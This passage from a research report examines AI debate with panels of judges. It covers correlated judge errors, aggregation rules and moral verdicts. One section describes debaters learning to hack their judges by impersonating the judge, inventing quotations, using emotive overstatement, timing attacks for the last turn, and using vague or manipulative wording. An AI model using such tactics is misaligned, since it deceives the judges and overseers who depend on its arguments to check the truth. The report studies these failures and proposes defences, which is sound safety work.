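The panels discussed so far are meant to represent people who disagree. An older argument for using several judges is that a group makes fewer mistakes than one person. Researchers can test this argument on factual questions with known answers.

### The jury theorem and shared errors

Condorcet's jury theorem favours larger panels when judges err independently and are each right more often than not. For an odd number n of such judges, each right with probability p, a majority is right with probability

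sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. When p is 0.6, nine judges are right 73% of the time and 101 judges about 98% of the time.

Judges who read the same debate rarely err independently, because one misleading argument can fool many of them at once. Suppose each judge is right with probability 0.775 in 80% of debates, but a misleading argument lowers this to 0.4 in the other 20%. Each judge is right 70% of the time overall. A panel of nine is right in 97% of the ordinary debates but only 27% of the misleading ones, or 83% overall. Past a certain size, adding judges lowers the panel's overall accuracy toward 80%, because a very large panel would be right in nearly every ordinary debate and wrong in nearly every misleading one.

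In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, applies this reasoning to debate. Debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. Juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but they can amplify biases the jurors share. A related paper, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and colleagues, 2026), calls for work on solutions. Carro and colleagues list four of the questions it raises about juries: how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse the jurors should be, whether they should deliberate, and whether a jury should include both people and AI judges.

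A common measure of shared error is the effective number of judges. Record each verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If every judge's errors have variance v and every pair of judges has correlation ρ, the average of n judges' errors has variance

v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For m independent judges, the variance would be v / m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 therefore count as 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges. Adding more judges can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is about 4.8 here.

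The effective number of judges describes how much a panel's average varies by chance, but doesn't predict how often the majority is right. In the example with misleading debates, the correlation is about 0.11, so nine judges count as 4.8 independent judges and a very large panel counts as 9.3, although the larger panel's majority is right less often.

### Votes from people with opposed beliefs

The 2026 study in which debates raised single judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% also tested panels. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements for each. Each pair had one true statement and one false statement, and the false one was more plausible to someone with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks that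 nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is unlikely to accept that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s.

The study had 507 participants, roughly half of whom began with the false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, without knowing what the judges believed. The table shows how often people chose the true statement. The two discussion rows count each person's own answer.

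| Who decides | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Three people, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Three people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| People who then talked in small groups | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who then talked with two AI judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The researchers formed 72 panels after the fact by grouping participants from three of their experiments into threes, where all three had read the same debate. The panel members never met to vote. Panels improved significantly under both voting rules (p = 0.028), but this improvement is measured against each panel's own vote before the debate. Choosing between a panel and a single judge requires comparing their accuracy after the debate.

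Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, 58.6% of people chose correctly after reading the debate. The jury theorem predicts that a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 62.8% of the time, and majority voting was right for 45 of the 72 panels (62.5%). But the improvement over a single judge is only about four points, which is less than the standard error of 5.7 points. The evidence that confidence weighting beats a plain majority is even weaker, since it got 47 panels right instead of 45.

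Confident people were right more often. Of the people who had read a debate on the statement they were judging, excluding those who went on to talk with AI judges, 61.3% were right. Of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75.0% were right, but only 27.6% of the whole group were that confident. A developer who kept only confident verdicts would need several times as many judges to collect the same number of verdicts.

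The panel's makeup mattered far more than the voting rule. After the debate, the majority vote was right 83.3% of the time when most of the panel's members had begun with the true general belief, and 41.7% of the time when most had begun with the false one. The gap was smaller for single judges, who were right 70.2% of the time if they began with the true belief and 44.4% if they began with the false one. Voting helped the panels that started out mostly right and did little for the others, as the theorem predicts when one group of judges is right more than half the time and the other less than half.

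The second group of judges still improved a great deal, from 20.0% before the debate. Overall, 20.7% of single judges switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4.3% switched the other way. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance, so the evidence that correcting judges on one question helps them with related questions is weak.

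Starting beliefs made much less difference in the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against the scientific literature, and could question the debaters between rounds. After debate, judges with mainstream views improved from 64.2% to 71.1%, and sceptics from 62.0% to 69.0%. With a single AI adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time, the mainstream judges got worse (63.4% to 56.0%) while the sceptics got better (59.3% to 64.3%). This suggests that debate makes the choice of judges less important, but the test for this difference between formats was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

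The two studies' results probably differ because the judges' starting beliefs matched the questions more closely in Carro and colleagues' study, which wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief. In Rahman and colleagues' study, a judge could doubt the official account of COVID-19 and still judge a specific claim about masks correctly. Those judges also worked alone. If mainstream judges and sceptics had tended to err on different claims, a mixed panel would have been more accurate than either group, but we can't tell from their accuracy figures whether their errors differed in this way.

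### Votes from AI judges

AI panels gained less. Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven judges and instructed each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief. They ran every debate before two panels, one where judges holding the true belief had a one-judge majority and one where judges holding the false belief did. In uniform panels, every judge was Claude Sonnet 4. In diverse panels, they assigned each judge one of five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at random, along with a demographic persona.

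| AI panel | Judges | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, majority vote | 3 | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Uniform, majority vote | 7 | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| Uniform, weighted by confidence | 3 | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Uniform, weighted by confidence | 7 | 63.1% | 62.1% | – |
| Uniform, discussion | 3 | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Uniform, discussion | 7 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
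| Uniform, discussion until consensus | 3 | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Diverse, discussion | 3 | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Diverse, discussion | 7 | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

None of the changes in accuracy from before to after the debate was significant, and seven judges did not end up significantly more accurate than three. Average accuracy was near 50% mostly because the design gave half of the panels a majority that was told to believe something false. With three judges and a majority vote, those panels were right 12.1% of the time both before and after the debate. Panels with a majority for the truth reached 95.5%.

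These judges may have been stubborn because they were following instructions. They were told to answer from the assigned belief but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that a model might find these demands contradictory. Weighting votes by confidence didn't help either, because judges with a false assigned belief were usually more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

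AI judges also share errors when nobody assigns them a belief. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten judges (five open-weight models, each with two kinds of prompt) which of two chatbot responses was better and compared their answers with trusted labels. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which gives the effective number of 3.5 calculated above.

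More accurate judges made more similar mistakes. On a sample of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using leading models from different companies didn't help, since their errors were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40).

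The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. This mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Weaker judges can therefore add independent evidence, but they also add mistakes.

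Judges' shared errors can mislead a developer about whether one debater is better than another. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of responses on samples of 100 questions. In one category, they found a significant difference in 79% of samples when their test treated all ten judges' votes as separate evidence, and in 52% when it counted each question once.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found even more overlap among nine models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. On the main dataset, the average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 2.2 independent ones. By this formula, no number of similar judges could count as more than 2.6.

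The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, while a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation, even when they were given the correct answers.

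The best single judge was about as good as the panel on this dataset (71.8%) and better on two others (84.2% against the panel's 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). But a developer needs an answer key to identify the best judge, and the best model on the first dataset, Qwen3-32B, was not the best on the second. Some of the "errors" are debatable, because people disagree persistently about how such sentences relate. When all nine models reject the human majority's answer, they may share a defensible reading.

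Smaller models show the same pattern. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries judged answers correctly 89.61% of the time. The best single judge reached 89.55% and cost a third as much. If all the judges on a panel are too ready to approve answers, a majority vote makes the problem worse. In 14 of the 20 settings that Elasky and colleagues examined, at least 70% of an AI judge's errors came from endorsing wrong answers.

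A developer might do better to spend money on more debate than on more judges. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge in their mathematics experiment, the accuracy of Alice's solutions fell, but letting Alice answer Bob's critique brought it almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. They did not compare an extra turn with an extra judge at equal cost.

### Should judges talk before they give a verdict?

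Discussion among people mostly increased their confidence. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, groups of two to four people talked for 3–10 minutes after reading a debate, with a neutral coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. People who questioned a single AI advocate also became more confident, from 57.4 to 73.4, while their accuracy fell slightly. If a reward depends on judges' stated confidence, collecting that confidence after a discussion would therefore inflate the reward without making it more accurate.

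People who talked with two AI judges, one assigned to each side, went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The AI judges in those groups lost most of what they had gained from the debate.

AI judges tended to conform when they talked among themselves. In uniform panels of three, a judge in the minority after the debate changed its answer 25.1% of the time during discussion, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges abandoned what they had been told more often when it was true (25.8%) than when it was false (17.7%), but the difference was not significant.

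Requiring consensus reduced accuracy significantly, from 49.0% to 44.0%, and nearly all the loss came from panels that had started with a correct majority. Part of the loss may be due to the scoring, which marked a panel wrong if it never reached agreement. About 16 panels never did, and the overall drop was 19 panels. The scoring would explain most of the drop if most of these deadlocked panels had started with a correct majority, but very little if few had.

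Discussion helped only the diverse panels. With seven judges, it raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of uniform panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The difference between these changes was significant (p < 0.001), but the diverse panels differed from the uniform ones in both models and personas, so the benefit could come from either. The diverse panels also started more accurate, and their final accuracy was only three points higher than before the debate. The study didn't test voting with diverse panels, so its results don't show whether a simple vote would have benefited as much from diversity.

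*SLMJury* tested one method in which small models acting as judges discussed whether an answer was correct, and no group did better than its strongest member had done alone. On present evidence, the safest choice when training debaters is to record every judge's verdict before any discussion. This is especially important for rewards based on group acceptance rates, because discussion could lead judges in the minority to change their verdicts before the developer counts them.

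### From factual accuracy to moral verdicts

Carro and colleagues left out subjective questions because a change in judges' beliefs wouldn't show that their judgement had improved. They plan to study these questions separately, with measures such as bias and fairness. For the same reason, no one can say how often a panel is right about assisted dying, or whether three judges are more reliable than one on that question.

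Findings about how judges behave carry over more easily, because they don't depend on an answer key. A developer can expect AI judges from different companies to vote alike on moral questions too, and can compare their verdicts to check. It is less certain that people would change their minds on moral questions as readily as they did about supersonic aircraft. The researchers chose unfamiliar topics on which people's beliefs were likely to be weak, but many people have firm views on assisted dying.

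Correcting for correlation is also harder to justify on a moral question. Suppose a developer notices that judges within each group tend to vote alike across many debates, and discounts their votes as redundant. If the correlation is 0.21 within each group and zero between them, the 60 judges in group 1 count as 4.5 and the 40 in group 2 as 4.4. The groups then have almost equal weight, so Q overtakes P, as it did under the equal-weight group mean.

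On a factual question, this correction would remove repeated mistakes. Here it reduces group 1's influence because its members share a moral view, which is a decision about whose views should count. A developer may have good reasons for weighting the groups equally, but those reasons can't be derived from the formula.

Confidence weighting raises the same difficulty. People who were confident about nuclear fusion were more often right, but a judge who is confident about assisted dying may have thought carefully or may simply be committed to one side. As with weighting by stakes, a difference of about 11% in favour of group 2 would be enough to put Q ahead of P, whether or not the extra confidence was justified.

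*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes an attempt to have an AI jury score 60 debates between different models without an answer key. The researchers set the results aside, partly because they had no human experts' verdicts to check them against. They instead based their conclusions about overconfidence on the fact that a model debating a copy of itself must have a 50% chance of winning.

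No published experiment appears to have trained debaters on the verdicts of a divided panel. Kenton and colleagues came closest in training, but used only one judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) developed debate strategies based on how well they persuaded a single AI judge on reading-comprehension questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues' 2026 study had real judges with opposed beliefs, but its debaters were models that defended assigned statements and received no further training, so the verdicts had no effect on how they argued.

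## How do debaters learn to exploit their judges?

When verdicts determine the reward, a debater can learn to exploit its judges' errors without any intention to deceive. If one of eight attempts at a turn happens to contain a phrase that judges find convincing for a bad reason, that attempt earns a higher reward than the others, and training makes the phrase more common.

Kenton and colleagues could measure judge hacking in their mathematics debates because they had the right answers. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved only about two thirds of the problems on its own, and the model in training soon overtook it. The researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC),

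(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FN are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores 0.

The reward can rise while the MCC falls. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.70 and the MCC is 0.76. If the model then learns to make its solutions look more convincing, the judge might accept 69 right solutions and 20 wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.89 and the MCC falls to 0.47, although the model solves no more problems than before.

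In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily when Alice, the debater who writes the solutions, trained alone, but stayed level for much longer when Alice trained with Bob, the critic. When training alone, Alice learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not develop these habits when Bob was there to object, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

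Tricks of this kind carry over easily to new questions because they work on almost any question, whereas a mathematical method works only on some. Kenton and colleagues offer this as an intuitive explanation for why models trained on the judge's verdicts earned nearly as much reward on new problems as on familiar ones, while the model trained on the true answers did noticeably worse on new problems. A model may therefore learn to use a trick on every question after it succeeds on only a few.

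### Eight votes from one judge

Averaging eight votes did not protect the judge from these tricks, because averaging reduces random variation between votes but doesn't correct an error the judge makes consistently. If the judge accepts a certain wrong solution 90% of the time, the average of eight votes has a standard error of about 0.11. With 800 votes the standard error would be about 0.01, but the average would still be close to 0.9.

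The same is true of a moral viewpoint. If a single AI judge voted as group 1 does in the assisted-dying example, argument P would earn about 0.95 and argument Q about 0.60, however many votes the developer collected. The reward would never reflect group 2's objections.

### What the critics learned

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won almost every debate, and the accuracy of Alice's solutions collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Even with these limits, Kenton and colleagues found critiques full of bold type and capital letters, in which Bob insisted that Alice's solution had a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

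Many of Bob's objections were fair, such as that Alice had skipped steps. Others were quibbles about the problem's wording, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. One version of Bob's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because its reward was always 1 minus Alice's. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution.

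Learning to exploit a judge seems to be easier than learning to correct one. In a separate test, Bob's reward was based on the true answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge of the correct verdict.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment, with a smaller model and easier mathematics problems, that produced worse hacking. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the other debater could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solutions kept getting better.

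One likely reason is that training compares a debater's attempts with one another. If harsh critiques reduce acceptance to 30% for right solutions and 10% for wrong ones, right solutions still earn more, and training still favours them. But this protection depends on the reward. Suppose an equally harsh critic halves the acceptance rates of P and Q in both groups:

| Argument | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest group rate | Double majority |
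|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (pleases the majority) | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.025 |
| Q (cross-group) | 0.30 | 0.2875 | 0.2875 | −0.20 |

The lowest group rate still ranks Q first, but the double-majority reward now ranks P first. A debater that loses in both groups limits its loss by doing well in its best group, as P does. This gives a developer who uses the double-majority reward a particular reason to keep the critic from overpowering the judges.

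Kenton and colleagues are not very worried about a dishonest critic, because they keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob, the critic, to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. Their position is reasonable if the critiques improve the answer, but it is less reassuring for moral debates in which people will read both sides.

Judges are easier to mislead when they accept a critic's claims without checking them. Elasky and colleagues found that in the two model pairings where debate did not help, the judges checked far fewer claims for themselves once a critic took part. They suggest testing for this drop in checking before relying on debate. On a moral question, a developer could put a false factual claim in a critique, such as an invented statistic about assisted dying, and count how many judges in each group notice it.

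### How much does the choice of judge or critic matter?

Best-of-n selection is a way to look for judge hacking that takes less compute than training. A model writes n answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every combination. Best-of-n picks the solution ranked k-th from the bottom of the 50 with probability (k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ. The top-scoring solution is therefore picked 18% of the time when n = 10, compared with 2% when n = 1.

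The main experiments used 28 problems from three areas: programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Stronger selection by the judge alone made programming solutions more convincing but less accurate, though it improved accuracy on visual puzzles by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and formal proofs. Selecting the strongest critiques instead of random ones made almost no further difference.

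Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train Bob alongside Alice, because untrained critics did no better than no critic in their preliminary runs. Best-of-n may understate the need for a trained critic, because it selects answers to one question at a time and can't reveal a trick that a model learns across thousands of questions. Neither result settles whether the critic needs training. If an untrained critic is enough, it would be the safer choice, since it can't learn to make spurious objections.

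In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) compared judges instead of critics, training two small language models on school mathematics with no opponent. The table shows how often the smaller model's solutions to new problems were correct, and how often its judge accepted them, before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Accepted before | Accepted after | Right before | Right after |
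|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% | 58% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% | 91% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% | 88% | 33% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 59% | 94% | 33% | 21% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 62% | 100% | 33% | 2% |

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong at the start tended to withstand longer training better. Size was a less reliable predictor, since the three judges with 7–8 billion parameters gave very different results. The flat accuracy in the first row is weak evidence of hacking, because training this small model on the true answers produced no clear improvement either. The large falls in accuracy are much stronger evidence.

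The wrong answers that fooled these judges often looked like ordinary mistakes. One solution to a problem about three people's drawings was correct until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, and the judge accepted it. A developer who looks only for capital letters or fake messages from the judge would miss this kind of hacking.

### Tactics that work on people

Presentation can mislead people too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative tactic: repeated appeals to early information, extra length, jargon or logical fallacies. On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to confirm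 an effect for any single tactic.

Only 30% of the judges could say afterwards which side had used a tactic, and those who could were less likely to have chosen that side (48% versus 63%). People also favoured the first speaker, judging correctly 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The AI judge in Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates usually favoured the second speaker.

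Liu and colleagues instructed the models to use these tactics and kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one AI judge. Their experiment therefore shows that people are susceptible to the tactics, but not how often models would learn them through training.

If training did discover such tactics, rewarding cross-group persuasion would not help much, because both groups probably share a weakness for length or jargon. Suppose the cautious argument R uses a tactic that adds 8.6 percentage points to its acceptance rate in each group. Its rates rise from 51.7% and 52.5% to 60.3% and 61.1%, and it beats a plain version of Q in both groups. Every reward that increases with the groups' acceptance rates would then be higher for R than for Q.

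### Training on moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether rewarding good moral arguments improves moral judgement. They trained a small Gemma 4 model on 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. In each, two duties conflicted, and a logic program confirmed that no action could satisfy both. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from each of five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism.

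The same model then acted as the judge. It compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its preference changed with the order. An argument's reward was its estimated strength in this tournament, minus a penalty if it was longer than the others. At the start, the judge agreed reasonably well with people. It was tested on pairs of arguments written by people, and when it picked a consistent winner, which it did for about two thirds of the pairs, it agreed with human ratings 78.5% of the time.

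During training, the arguments became more decisive. "Must" and "should" became more common, while "because" and "even if" became rarer. This happened under all five ethical standpoints, so the model had learned a way of writing more than a moral doctrine. The researchers then tested its judgement on new material:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reverses when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
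| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model's verdicts survived a change of order more often, but its sycophancy hardly changed and it became worse at understanding fables. A developer who checked only for order effects would have wrongly concluded that its judgement had improved. When the trained model judged other people's arguments, however, its order-dependent preferences rose from 29.9% to 38.5%, which is a reason to keep the judge fixed or use a separate one.

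De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran each version of the training only once, though two variations on the method showed the same general pattern. No person rated the arguments the model wrote, and the model had no opponent, who might have challenged the user's framing. The results are still a warning for moral debates, because a judge that agrees fairly well with people about argument quality can teach a model to sound sure of itself without judging any better.

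### Appeals to the majority

Nobody has tested the aggregation rules themselves in this way. The weaknesses described below are inferences from how each rule calculates the reward, supported by related experiments where possible.

Majority and average-vote rewards encourage debaters to appeal to whatever the largest group of judges already believes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two language models to write campaign statements for election candidates. Twenty simulated voters compared two statements at a time, and training reinforced the one that most of them preferred. After training, one model, Qwen3-8B, won 52.4% of the votes against its untrained version. The share of its statements with populist rhetoric rose from 26.7% to 30.0%, and the share with disinformation rose from 5.7% to 7.0%. El and Zou did not try any other voting rule, so competition for votes in general,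 rather than majority voting, may have caused these increases.

A simple check is to recalculate the result with the group sizes swapped. With 40 judges in group 1 and 60 in group 2, P's share of the votes would fall from 61% to 44%, while Q's would fall only from 59% to 58.5%. A large drop means that the debater has adapted to the majority on its training panel. The check requires group labels but no new verdicts.

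Held-out groups provide a stricter test. A developer could train the debater on the verdicts of groups 1 and 2, then show its arguments to people who disagree along different lines, such as disabled people or doctors. If these people accept the arguments much less often than the training groups did, the debater has probably learned what appeals to the training groups in particular.

A bad argument can still pass this test, because different judges can share an error. Wang gave a Llama judge some of the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. The answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge had little effect on the Llama judge, but some that had fooled the two larger ones fooled it too.

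### Crowded lists of arguments

Rankings invite a debater to influence the list that judges compare, because near-copies and weak arguments can both change the Borda winner.

A judge that compares two solutions can also be easier to exploit than one that assesses each separately. Kenton and colleagues tried both, and the model learned to hack the comparing judge faster. That judge often chose between the solutions on grounds other than correctness, although the researchers had expected that seeing a correct solution would help it reject a wrong one.

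To check whether a trained debater's success depends partly on the arguments it competes against, a developer can have judges rank its argument against a fixed list written by other people or models. The developer should then recalculate the ranking without near-copies and with different numbers of weak arguments. If the winner changes, the choice of competing arguments affects the result. Judges should also give a separate verdict on each argument, which would reveal a winner that they only dislike less than the rest.

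### Wording that each group reads its own way

Rewarding debaters for persuading judges across groups encourages them to use vague language. A debater could argue that the law should "let doctors honour a dying patient's wishes". Judges in group 1 may take this to mean that doctors could prescribe a lethal drug, while judges in group 2 may think it only lets patients refuse treatment. Both groups could then vote for the same sentence while disagreeing about what the law should allow. Vague wording differs from blandness because each group may find its own reading forceful.

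Suppose this argument wins 54 of the 60 judges in group 1 and 32 of the 40 in group 2. Its lowest group rate is 0.80, far above Q's 0.575. To test whether the groups accepted the same claim, the developer can ask every judge whether the proposal would allow a specific case, such as a doctor prescribing a lethal drug to a patient with six months to live.

If 51 of the 54 supporters in group 1 say yes, but only 8 of the 32 in group 2 do, the two groups have accepted different proposals. If we count only supporters who understood that the proposal covers lethal drugs, the acceptance rates are 85% and 20%, and the lowest rate is now well below Q's. For a fair comparison, the developer would need to ask the same questions about Q.

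Making these questions part of the reward would encourage clearer writing. But a debater might learn to be clear only about the cases that judges are asked about, so some questions should stay out of training. The opponent can also help, since it has a reason to ask what the proposal would allow whenever a clear answer would lose the debater votes.

### Errors in simulated jurors

When jury learning or AI personas supply the verdicts, a debater can learn to exploit the differences between simulated jurors and real ones. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries compare four chatbots, and had GPT-4o play each of those people in the same experiment. The simulations recovered the overall ranking of the chatbots. But they predicted individual choices far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow, and they were much more alike than the real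 participants. This last error would most distort a reward based on the lowest group rate or a low quantile, because simulated jurors who are too alike can hide a group's objections.

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, asked a language model which of two headlines readers had clicked more often. It was right 53.7% of the time without this training and 86.5% of the time after they trained it on records of real clicks. Clicking on a headline is much simpler than judging a moral debate, but the result supports training simulated jurors on real verdicts instead of relying on a persona prompt.

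Training will still exploit any errors that remain. Suppose ten arguments would each win 57.5% of group 2, and their predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest prediction will be about 15 points too high on average, or about 22 points too high with 50 arguments. A reward model can therefore look accurate on a random sample of arguments but badly overestimate the ones that training selects.

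The best check is to show the debater's highest-scoring arguments to new human judges at regular intervals. With about 44 judges from group 2, a 15-point error would be twice its standard error. If predicted acceptance keeps rising while real acceptance does not, the debater is exploiting the simulation. The developer can then stop training or add the new verdicts to the model's data.

Fresh judges can confirm that an argument persuades people, but not that it is honest. El and Zou asked people to compare product descriptions that one of their models wrote before and after training with simulated customers. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so what it learned in training also worked on real people. But the share of its descriptions that misrepresented the product also rose, from 2.3% to 2.6%. Developers should therefore have someone separately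 check the factual claims in winning arguments, including claims that every group of judges accepted.
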